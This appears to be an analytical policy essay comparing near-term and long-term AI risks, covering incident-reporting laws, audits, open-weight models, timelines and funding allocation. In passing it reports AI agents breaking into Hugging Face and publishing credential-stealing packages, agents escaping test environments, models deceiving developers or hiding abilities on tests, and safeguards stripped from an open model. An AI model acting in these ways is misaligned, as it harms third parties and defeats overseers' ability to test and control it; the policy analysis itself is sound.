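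Stix and Maas recommend such an agreement only when the underlying disagreement looks impossible to settle soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. AI probably meets both conditions. People who put the chance of extinction at 10% and people who put it near zero are unlikely to agree this year, and companies are releasing new agents in the meantime.

Possible areas for cooperation include military AI, disinformation and systems that manipulate people's choices. For example, someone focused on the present might restrict manipulative systems to protect consumers, while someone focused on the distant future might do so because a government could use them to make its own values permanent.

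Stix and Maas argue that unity helps, citing the scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists agreed on specific policies, persuaded officials and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. By contrast, nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and missed a chance to win political support for responsible development. But a few chosen cases can't show that unity or its absence caused these outcomes, since the American and Soviet governments may have wanted the treaty anyway.

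Stix and Maas also admit that these agreements can be brittle. Two groups might back the same audit law and then disagree when a developer wants to release an audited model openly. An early deal can also cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result is agreement on a vague principle, such as "developers should act responsibly", which requires nobody to do anything. A certification scheme with named tests is much harder to agree on, but it would change what companies do.

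Some disputes continue because people are arguing about different things. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, separate the assessment of a risk from the politics of discussing it. Assessing a risk means estimating how likely the event is, how bad it would be and how far anyone could control it. The politics concerns who gains from the discussion.

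Sætra and Danaher recommend assessing AI risks with methods that companies already use, such as a risk matrix, which plots each danger by likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, runaway AI is unlikely but has an enormous impact, while discrimination is almost certain but has a smaller one. They think governments can handle both near-term and long-term AI risks, just as a chemical company can prevent spills this year while planning for the end of its carbon-intensive business.

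A matrix can show where two people disagree, but a legislature can't use it to decide how many biased rejections matter as much as a small chance of extinction. Some critics would also refuse to fill one in because they see the choice of which risks to measure as already political. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies". Sætra and Danaher admit that a truce with such critics is a slim possibility, limited to a few areas such as audits.

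### Incident reporting

Regulators can use reports of injuries linked to chatbots to identify unsafe products, and reports of agents escaping their test environments as warnings of a loss of control. A reporting law serves both purposes only if it requires reports of both kinds of event.

California's SB 53 sets a very high threshold for reporting AI incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, three of its four categories of "critical safety incident" require physical harm to have already occurred. A developer must report a loss of control, or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), only if someone dies or is injured. The catastrophic-risk category uses the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth category covers models that deceive their developers, but only when the deception shows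 a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard for a developer to judge.

The EU's definition of a reportable incident starts at a single death or serious harm to someone's health, and includes breaches of fundamental rights. But its drafters wrote it for finished AI products before they added rules for the underlying models, and it covers hacking poorly. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did no physical damage, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to European regulators, although it did report it. The European Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable, but they don't bind companies or courts. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded a registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

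| Event | Covered by SB 53's definition? | Covered by the EU's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to one user's suicide | Probably not | Yes |
| A hiring tool illegally marks down thousands of women | No | Probably, once someone finds out |
| An agent breaks into another company and nobody is hurt | Usually not | Only under the Commission's guidelines |
| A thief copies an unreleased model and nobody is hurt | No | Only under the Commission's guidelines |

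The EU column combines a duty on developers of the most powerful models with a duty that applies to high-risk systems such as hiring tools. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* describes the second duty.

An executive order in California asks officials to recommend a wider definition that would cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI proposes that developers report cyberattacks by a model, theft of its weights and its escape from their controls, even if no one is hurt. That would close California's gaps in the last two rows of the table. It would probably still leave out the suicide and the hiring tool, because the proposal covers deaths and injuries only if they fall under the law's catastrophic-risk categories or automated AI research.

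### Five other tools

Regulators often learn about problems from people inside companies. Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* predicts that California will rely on whistleblowers to find out whether developers are obeying the law. Whether such a law protects whistleblowers depends on what they report. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the protection as covering staff and contractors who report catastrophic risks. An engineer who discovers that a chatbot's self-harm safeguards fail after an hour of conversation may have to rely on general employment law instead. If the law covered reports of any serious danger to the public, it would protect both that engineer and a colleague who sees a model hiding its abilities.

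Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm they would otherwise have to pay for. According to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, American law generally makes AI developers liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. Few precautions are well established for a technology this new. A rule that demanded less of victims would help a family suing over a chatbot, but would do less about catastrophe, because no company could pay for a million deaths and nobody could sue after extinction.

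Courts could extend liability to larger risks through the way they calculate damages. Noema suggests punitive damages when a harm that a court can compensate could easily have become an uninsurable disaster. Suppose an agent does $2 million of damage to a hospital's network, with a 1-in-1,000 chance that it would have spread and done $20 billion of damage. A court could add the expected cost of the disaster, $20 million, and make the company pay $22 million. But someone would have to estimate that probability, and each side's experts would disagree about it, much as they do in the policy debate.

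Whether outside audits work against both kinds of risk depends on what the auditor has to check. The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft bill and forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, would have made large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have had full access to records, staff and systems, but they would have checked whether a company was following its own plan for severe risks. A company could therefore have passed while its chatbot gave teenagers dangerous advice.

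Arnold and Toner suggest that federal agencies require outside certification for at least some of the AI they buy. Agencies could buy both simple screening software and frontier models, so this rule could cover both kinds of risk. Arnold and Toner also propose a public body to oversee the auditors, like the one that oversees firms auditing American companies' accounts. Without that oversight, an auditor that depends on a developer for its income might overlook problems.

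Security standards can protect a model, its users or both. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law*. This requirement makes it harder for a terrorist or a foreign state to steal a dangerous model, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying users' private conversations. A standard that also covered customer records and the permissions given to agents would reduce blackmail and fraud as well as the danger of a model escaping.

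Public technical staff may be the most flexible tool, because people can move between problems faster than a legislature can amend a law. Arnold and Toner recommend higher public salaries and simpler federal hiring. The June draft offered CAISI $300 million over three years, about ten times its current annual budget. How flexible the staff would be depends on whom the law lets them help. If CAISI could lend specialists to the EEOC, the agency could use them to examine hiring software, but a mandate limited to weapons and cyberattacks would rule that out.

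Some skills are useful in both jobs, though not every specialist could do both. Krakovna gives the examples of interpretability, which means working out how a model reaches its answers, and defence against inputs designed to fool a model. An agency that hired for these skills would get more use out of a small team.

### Where the policies conflict

Work on one category of risk could impede work on the other because time and staff are limited, though Arbel and colleagues see no reason to think it will. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in American states in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. A bill that covers both kinds of harm could save time in committee, but it could also draw opponents of either part. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* advised policymakers to spend most of their time on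 more urgent risks while learning to understand the existential one. The break-ins of 2026 later made some of the long-term concerns look more urgent.

Open-weight models divide people more sharply. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which MIT researchers spent about $200 removing the safeguards from a model made by Meta. The original model had refused to help obtain the 1918 influenza virus, but the altered version answered the request. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that instructions are not the hardest part of making a biological weapon, but they still count deterring open-source development among the benefits of regulating present harms, because developers can't control such models after release.

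Narayanan and Kapoor reach almost the opposite conclusion in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that restricting powerful models to a few companies would concentrate power, limit independent research, and leave many products exposed to the same flaw, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. In a second essay for the institute, from May 2026, they add that restrictions can gain only a few months because open models follow closely behind the best closed ones. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, then gave up, and that encryption became the basis of online banking.

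Delaying a model's open release by a few months could still be valuable if hospitals and software companies used the time to repair their systems. Present harms give reasons both for and against open release, since outside researchers can examine an open model for bias, but anyone can remove its protections against sexual deepfakes. A government could require tests before an open release and give defenders early access, which would delay some useful models without banning them. This would not satisfy people who think a sufficiently capable model should never be open.

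National rules on frontier models can also override state protections. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating AI development for three years, while leaving them free to regulate its use. That distinction is hard to draw because a state that makes a developer check its training data for racial bias is regulating development to prevent harm from use. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that 38 states passed more than 100 AI laws in the year before SB 53, most of them on consumer protection and bias.

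Politicians have also offered popular protections against present harms in exchange for fewer state AI rules. According to Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws*, Republicans were negotiating in June 2026 over a package that would combine children's online safety and deepfake laws with limits on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office said the package would displace only state laws on the subjects it covered.

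That would be far narrower than a general freeze. The White House's March framework would also spare general laws that protect consumers and children (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). But a general law against deception doesn't require a lender to test its software. Representative Trahan's proposal to let stricter state laws stand would avoid the conflict.

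Investigators may need to know exactly how an agent escaped, but publishing those details could help an attacker repeat it. According to the text on Counsel Stack, SB 53 allows only officials with a specific need to know to see reports about developers' internal use of their models. The public gets only a yearly summary of critical incidents, without company names. Parents choosing a chatbot, or a lawyer looking for other victims, need more than that. Officials could publish the product's name, the harm and the remedy soon after an incident, and withhold the technical method until companies have fixed the flaw.

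The last conflict arises when tests cover only extreme dangers. A team checking whether a model can help design a weapon learns little about how the model responds to a suicidal teenager. Adding some tests for everyday harms would probably add little expense once the team has access to the model, though it would take some of the specialists' time. Arnold and Toner point out that red teaming results often cannot be reproduced, so better measurement methods would help with both kinds of test.

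### When experts disagree about the odds

Governments have to act before anyone settles these disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that ordinary compromise will work, because some defences against one danger make the other worse. They recommend policies that stay useful, or at least harmless, even if the beliefs behind them prove wrong. Their main example is resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from damage.

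Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and think three make sense whatever happens with AI. Those three are protecting democratic institutions such as the free press, building expertise in government, and setting up practical defences such as early warning systems. The fourth group includes open models and competition between regulators, both of which could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would pursue this group cautiously and be ready to change course, but that is a poor safeguard for open models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

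Their May 2026 essay makes more specific proposals. Suppliers could screen synthetic biology orders, and governments could track dangerous materials and pay experts to find weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. But resilience measures such as better backups, which can help a hospital recover from a cyberattack, would do little against AI that had taken control of the government.

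Arbel and colleagues suggest another rule for deep uncertainty, maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. At worst, open release might lead to an engineered pandemic, and strict central control to a lasting dictatorship. Policymakers using the rule would still have to judge which of these is worse and whether both are plausible enough to count.

Governments can also fund research to reduce the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor want more research on how criminals use AI, and joint studies by researchers who disagree. For example, a sceptic and a worried researcher could agree in advance on which test results from an AI agent would change each of their minds.

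The rules that Bengio and colleagues proposed, which tighten automatically at set thresholds, could turn such a test into policy. For example, if outside testers gave an agent 100 chances to take over a copy of a hospital's network and it succeeded five times, its developer would have to strengthen its containment before wider use. A sceptic should expect the rule to have little effect and so has little reason to oppose it, while a worried person gets protection if the danger proves real. The same approach could work for present harms, with a chatbot losing access to young users if testers can regularly get around its self-harm safeguards in conversation.

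The threshold has to measure something relevant. SB 53 relies on a threshold for training compute, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less compute. Public data don't show whether the internal OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was above that threshold. LawAI would instead require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, and let officials add new kinds of incident without waiting for the legislature. Tests of ability can be gamed too, because a developer that knew a test was coming could train a model to do badly on it, so outside testers would have to keep some tests secret.

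Thresholds are of little use if nobody is ready to act when a model crosses one. *Radical Optionality* argues for preparing governments for a wide range of futures, on the assumptions that transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. One way to prepare is to keep staff who can be reassigned quickly. For example, thirty specialists could spend most of the year testing chatbots and hiring tools, with a legal duty to switch within a day to an emergency involving a frontier model. Routine work would slow during the emergency, and the team would need regular practice on frontier models to be useful in one.

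### A policy that works tolerably well under both views

A single incident office could combine several of these ideas. Suppose a state makes AI companies report any death or serious injury to which their product contributed. They must also report when an agent escapes, a model carries out a cyberattack or someone steals a model, even if nobody is hurt. The office has forty investigators who can demand records, and it publishes a summary of each case without details that would help an attacker. The investigators cost $250,000 each, or $10 million a year in total. The office would hear about three of the four events in the table above, but finding the biased hiring tool would still take an audit.

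The next table compares the office with other uses of the same money. The scores are invented, and a score of 100 means the most good that $10 million could do under each view.

| Use of $10 million | If catastrophe is very unlikely | If catastrophe is a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce rules on hiring software | 100 | 10 |
| Test frontier models for extreme dangers | 10 | 100 |
| Spend half on each | 55 | 55 |
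| Incident office | 65 | 65 |

The office is never the best choice, but its lowest score is 65, compared with 10 for either specialist programme. If it scored only 40 under each view, a government that wanted to hedge should pay for two smaller specialist teams instead, because splitting the money that way scores 55 (third row). That score assumes that half the money does half the good. If the first few million dollars do the most good, splitting the money would score above 55, and the office would have to beat that higher score.

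Critics on both sides could reply that 65 is far too generous. A report doesn't give a rejected applicant a job or stop the release of a dangerous model, and the first serious loss of control might come without a smaller incident as warning. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes SB 53, which mainly requires companies to disclose their intentions. The stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed would have required audits and prohibited some releases.

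The Great American AI Act draft drew complaints from both sides of the debate within days. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Unions and consumer advocates also opposed the draft, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A compromise that draws complaints from both sides may be weak against both kinds of risk, so the complaints aren't evidence that it is balanced.

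The incident office would be stronger if its findings had automatic consequences. For example, after a second escape in a year, a developer might have to stop similar tests until investigators approved its containment. A chatbot company might have to withdraw a feature if the same fault in it caused a second death. Companies would resist these requirements much more than the duty to report, so legislators would probably be tempted to trade them away first.

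## Does dividing risks by time distort priorities?

Dividing AI risks by time makes some of them easy to overlook, especially slow damage to institutions and attacks that existing AI could already make catastrophic. It also encourages people to treat loss of control as a distant problem, although some forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers next year. It is much less clear how much money or effort the division has misdirected. A government that dropped the division would still have to split its budget some other way.

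### Four questions in two labels

The four things that Prunkl and Whittlestone found writers mixing up under "near-term" and "long-term" correspond to four questions:

- Capability: does the problem come from existing AI or from much more advanced systems?
- Impact: will people feel the effects now or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do researchers understand the problem?
- Extremity: how much damage could it do?

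Each answer lies on a scale. People usually picture a near-term issue as one with existing AI, immediate effects, good evidence and limited damage, and a long-term issue as the opposite. The table below applies the four questions to four risks. The entries are rough judgements, and specialists might dispute some of them.

| Risk | AI it requires | When the damage comes | Certainty | Possible scale |
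|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Existing, often simple | Now, though it can hold back a career for decades | High that it happens, lower on how often | Serious for each applicant, not catastrophic |
| AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Existing frontier models or slightly better ones | Possibly any day | Moderate, since smaller attacks have happened | From one hospital to a national power grid |
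| Gradual loss of independent journalism | Existing | Over ten or twenty years | Low, since AI is one cause among several | Small each year, possibly very large in total |
| Loss of control of an advanced system | Probably better than today's | Unknown, perhaps within a few years | Low and disputed | Up to extinction |

Only the hiring software clearly fits its usual label. The infrastructure attack is near-term if classified by the capability it requires or by its date, but long-term if classified by its scale. A team handling complaints about near-term harms would probably have no power engineers, while a team for long-term risks might be waiting for more advanced models.

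The loss of journalism doesn't fit well as either a near-term or a long-term risk. Suppose readers get their local news from AI summaries and stop visiting the newspaper's website. The newspaper loses advertising income and lays off the reporter who covered the city council. Nobody can point to a victim that year, and no one would call it a catastrophe. But if the same thing happens in most towns for fifteen years, voters may no longer be able to find out what their governments are doing.

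Prunkl and Whittlestone worry most about cases where existing AI has effects far in the future. They ask whether biased decisions could make inequality permanent, and whether products that collect a lot of data are changing how much privacy people expect. They place their research in this area because others have neglected it, so they have some professional interest in pointing out the gap.

### The neglected middle

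Two years after trying to reconcile presentists and futurists, Baum argued in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020) that both groups had overlooked the period between the near and long term. Baum defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or has a clear path to deployment, long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as everything in between.

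Baum's hypothesis was that both camps have reason to care about some part of the medium term. Presentists' concerns may continue into it. For example, someone who opposes autonomous weapons because they can't tell soldiers from civilians will need to decide whether to keep opposing them if later versions can. Futurists have reason to care because people will build human-level AI during this period, under whatever laws and institutions exist by then. The alternative is that the medium term is what Baum called a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and too mild to interest futurists.

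Baum looked for evidence in four areas: governance institutions, cooperation between developers, companies' incentives and the military. The results were mixed, and the evidence was strongest for institutions because they tend to last. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it had after the Second World War, so an agency set up for today's AI might still be in charge when far more capable systems arrive. Military equipment lasts too. The United States plans to fly B-52 bombers from the 1960s into the 2050s, and simple targeting software from the 2020s could still be on board.

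The evidence that people have neglected the medium term is weaker. Baum knew of only two earlier publications explicitly about it, both by Edward Parson and colleagues. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), Parson's group described the missing topic as AI that transforms societies while staying mostly under human control. But Baum acknowledged that many researchers had touched on medium-term topics without using the name, so the low count partly reflects how rarely anyone used the label. Baum also worked out what each camp ought to care about without asking its members.

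American policy documents give some support to the idea. Hung and colleagues found that the federal documents they analysed rarely mentioned inequality or worse jobs, problems that could grow for decades while people remain in control of AI. Some private money does go to such problems, including through Humanity AI's programmes on work and democracy.

### Damage that accumulates

A long series of smaller harms could also end in catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this accumulative risk, in which many disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to recover until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The paper contrasts this with decisive risk, in which one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, kills or permanently cripples humanity.

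Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. It has four steps:

1. A disturbance starts in one place, such as an error in a model that banks use.
2. It spreads to other systems that depend on the first.
3. It combines with other disturbances, and they make one another worse. For instance, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
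4. The whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, much as glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

Separate assessments could miss this. Suppose a country can recover from a long blackout if at least one of four things still works: backup power, banking, emergency communications or public trust in official instructions. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four fail in one blackout out of 10,000. If AI-related damage raises each chance to 30%, all four fail in 81 out of 10,000. An office that monitored only banking would report that the risk of banking failure had tripled, while the risk of all four failing had grown 81-fold. These numbers are invented, and in reality one failure would often cause another, which would make total failure more likely in both cases.

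In Kasirzadeh's main example, manipulative AI assistants, insecure household devices, mass surveillance, lost jobs and violated rights have weakened society by 2040. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, old disinformation turns people against each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This example is less gradual than the theory behind it. Kasirzadeh argues that a modest shock could bring down an already fragile society, but an attack that leaves billions of people without electricity would be a catastrophe for any society. A more convincing example would use a shock that a healthier society had survived before.

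One of the two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become a global one. Covid-19 does illustrate how shocks spread, but it is a poor example of permanent collapse because most economies recovered. Connections also let countries that are coping better send others vaccines, loans and spare parts. The theory is therefore more convincing for catastrophic risk than for existential risk, and Kasirzadeh allows for this weaker version.

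The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and suggests monitoring for warning signs and building computer simulations. This plan is sensible, but it doesn't yet answer the objection. Unless researchers say in advance what level of damage would be dangerous, they could interpret any bad year as a step towards collapse. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one, but gives no probability for either.

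Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks need central control, similar to the controls on nuclear weapons, while accumulative risks need many specialised bodies that share data, as financial regulators do when they watch for a banking crisis. Kasirzadeh also says that only some present harms could contribute to the end of civilisation, so it would be a mistake to present them all as steps towards it. Biased hiring software is worth fixing for the applicants' sake, and speculating about how it might lead to collapse adds little to the case.

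### Labels that go out of date

Labels based on dates also need revising whenever forecasts change. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that it was once a bold claim that anything like human-level AI might arrive before 2050. In 2016, one writer wrote 8,500 words arguing that advanced AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036. People who expected it much later could sensibly give its problems lower priority than bias, surveillance and poor working conditions.

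The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) reports that the average forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 50 years away to about five within five years. AI researchers' estimates of the time until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people also fell, by about 30% between surveys in 2022 and 2023.

Forecasts can also move back to earlier dates. In 2025, the AI Futures Project published a well-known scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027. In February 2026, its forecasters judged that progress had run at about two-thirds of the pace they expected, and moved AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Nine months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), they all said that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers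 deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait, though for a different event. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that a panel of experts and successful forecasters, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave 2050 as its median date for AGI. AGI here meant AI that outperforms top specialists on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the cost of a person.

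Recent results are a reason to give such late dates somewhat less weight. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. However, accurate forecasts over 18 months don't guarantee accurate forecasts about AGI.

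If the AI Futures forecasters are right, the technology behind a "long-term" risk could arrive before the remedy for a "near-term" harm. Under their forecasts, a superhuman AI researcher could exist before December 2027, when the EU's duties for hiring software begin to apply. Paul Christiano sees a high risk of AI takeover in the three years ending in late 2029. A new law that entered into force in January 2027 would not apply in full until 2031 if it followed the four-year schedule of the EU's AI Act.

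Defining the long term by capability doesn't avoid the problem. Baum's long term begins with human-level general intelligence. Ord mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued that the best existing models should already count as AGI. By that standard, Baum's long term has already begun. Ord would use a slightly stricter standard but agrees that the question is now debatable.

A government that in 2016 assigned the risk of losing control of AI to a unit with ten-year research grants may have made a reasonable decision. But the label "long-term" could lead it to keep that arrangement after the forecasts that justified it have changed.

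### Two research communities

Researchers on the two kinds of risk also tend to work separately. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security, covering 2020 to 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of AI safety, such as "power-seeking", and 102 typical of AI ethics, then used a language model to remove papers that were not about either subject. Of the 6,442 papers left, about 45% matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms, and nearly 10% both.

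Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of authors who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. In 83.1% of the links, both authors belonged to the same community. A rough calculation from the number of links on each side suggests the figure would have been about 51% if people had chosen co-authors without regard to community.

But the 83.1% partly reflects how the study assigned people to communities. It labelled authors by the terms in their papers, and co-authors always have at least one paper in common. Two people who have written only with each other will get the same label, whatever their interests. Someone who had written only safety papers could not be linked to someone who had written only ethics papers, because any joint paper would count towards both records. The cross-community links must therefore involve people who had worked on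 both subjects but whom the study assigned to one community. The study found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had such mixed records.

Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random. That doesn't solve the problem, because shuffling also removes the agreement that comes from two authors sharing a paper. A fairer test would label each author using only papers written without the co-author they are being compared with.

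The study also describes the connections between the communities as fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was 53% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration has little to do with the divide. The difference was somewhat larger for distance, with 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs able to reach each other in five links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

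A co-authorship graph can't show whether people read and use each other's work, why they work apart, or whether they would achieve more together. Heart surgeons and epidemiologists may seldom write papers together, but both reduce deaths from heart disease. The study also leaves out journals, company reports and preprints (papers posted before peer review), which matter a great deal in AI research. The two communities differ in training and methods as well as in the risks they study, so labels based on time may not be the cause of the separation. And the graph has no budget data, so it can't show that the separation distorted anyone's priorities.

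### Should "AI safety" mean preventing catastrophe?

How people define AI safety affects which researchers get grants and which experts officials consult. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for example, dropped bias from its work when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. They reject a narrower definition, common in practice, that covers mainly catastrophic harm from future systems.

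One argument against dividing risks by time is that near-term and long-term harms can have the same cause. A language model may produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because its training data contained both. Technical work such as interpretability can also help with both kinds of harm.

They share the suspicion that talk of distant disasters helps companies resist rules on current products. They also think the narrow definition excludes useful people. Two teams might run almost identical experiments on an existing model, but only the team that links its results to a future catastrophe would count as doing safety research.

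One worry about the broad definition is that work on catastrophe would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. Projects would compete on how much harm they could prevent, and work on catastrophe would still come first if it could prevent the most, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it could not.

This reply leaves open how to weigh a small chance of mass death against many biased rejections, a difficulty that also limits risk matrices. Their argument also relies on a favourable comparison between a research community that always chooses projects by how much harm they should prevent and one that considers only catastrophes. The first is almost certain to do better. Real grant committees may favour visible victims, recent headlines and familiar methods, so a danger that has never occurred might need a protected budget to be considered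 fairly.

Even under the broad definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude much of the research on who may legitimately hold power and on justice for people AI has already harmed, because the main aim of that research is not to reduce harm. If a union objects to software managing its members at all, however accurate the software is, its main concern would still fall outside AI safety.

### What the division is good for

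The strongest reason to keep some division is that people disagree. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the tension between working on extreme problems and working on well-understood ones may be a central cause of the split. They also point to disagreements about values, such as whether the worst-off should come first, and about facts, such as how fast AI will advance. Someone who puts the worst-off first may choose to work on discrimination even if they accept every forecast of danger, and giving both fields one name would not change that.

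Time labels can also be useful when writers define them carefully. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use Baum's three periods and argue that AI that people already use or will soon have could make an existential catastrophe more likely. Their definitions let them discuss a long-term consequence of near-term AI without contradiction.

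Dividing risks by time also lets people specialise. An employment lawyer and a virologist can each do a great deal to reduce harm from AI without keeping up with the other's field. Where their work overlaps, they can share a technical team.

Merging the two fields could also hide how money is divided between them, a choice someone would still have to make. Suppose a legislature gives $20 million to a single AI safety office, and its director spends $18 million testing whether frontier models can help people build weapons. If the published budget has one line, a civil rights group would have to work out the split from contracts and staff lists. With separate lines for discrimination, fraud, attacks on infrastructure, damage to institutions and loss of control, legislators would have to vote on the split in public. These categories would still make sense if forecasts changed, and a project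 to study AI's effect on local newspapers could apply for money set aside for damage to institutions.

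## How should effort be spread over early, middle and late arrival of transformative AI?

A funder that has set aside money to prevent loss of control still has to decide which years to prepare for. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, a grant to test AI agents next spring might help, but a scholarship for an 18-year-old who wants to work on AI policy will not. If it arrives in 2045, that student could be running a regulator, and the tests will have covered models that went out of use years earlier.

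Careful forecasts of transformative AI span too many years to settle how effort should be spread. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, which leaves a 25% chance that it comes even later. A funder who planned only for 2034 would probably be many years off in either direction.

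### Dividing a budget between scenarios

The basic rule is to move money to wherever the next dollar does the most expected good, and to stop when it would do equal good in every scenario. For each scenario:

expected good of the next dollar = probability × leverage × what one more dollar adds

Leverage is the good that a unit of effort does if transformative AI arrives at a given time. With a leverage of 1.5, the same work does 50% more good than with a leverage of 1.

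The last term usually shrinks as spending grows. A common way to model this is with a logarithm, which means that every doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $20 million to $40 million. One more dollar then adds an amount proportional to 1 ÷ spending, so the next dollar does equal good everywhere when

(probability × leverage) ÷ spending

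is the same for all scenarios. Each scenario's share of the budget is therefore proportional to its probability times its leverage. The numbers below are invented.

| Arrival | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 35% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 41% |
| Late | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 24% |

If returns were constant, so that the hundredth million did as much good as the first, all the money would go to the middle scenario, where each dollar would be worth 0.52, against 0.45 in the early scenario and 0.30 in the late one. Returns can also diminish more slowly than a logarithm implies. If the good done grew with the square root of spending, the early, middle and late scenarios would get 36%, 48% and 16% of the money.

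Small changes in a forecast make little difference under this rule. Moving five percentage points of probability from the middle scenario to the early one raises the early share from 35% to 41%. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. Large changes have more effect, and 56% of the budget would go to early arrival if the probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

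### Work that keeps its value

The rule so far is too strict because it assumes that work aimed at one scenario is useless in the others. A method for detecting that an agent has left its test environment might still be useful in 2040, while a briefing written for this year's committee chairs would not.

Suppose that work aimed at early arrival keeps 20% of its value if AI arrives in the middle or late period instead. For every extra dollar of early work, the funder can then cut 20 cents from each of the other two budgets without leaving either scenario worse off, so the extra dollar adds only 60 cents to total spending. With logarithmic returns, the budget shares become 59% early, 29% middle and 12% late.

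Out of $100 million, the early scenario now gets $59 million instead of $35 million. The middle scenario gets $29 million directly, and another $12 million worth of early work carries over, which brings it back to $41 million. The late scenario also ends up with as much as before. With constant returns the change is larger, because the whole budget moves from the middle scenario to the early one.

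Early work can also do harm later. A campaign that tells legislators to expect catastrophe by 2028 might make them less willing to listen in 2035. If every dollar spent on early work cancelled out ten cents' worth of work in each later scenario, the early share would fall to about 30%.

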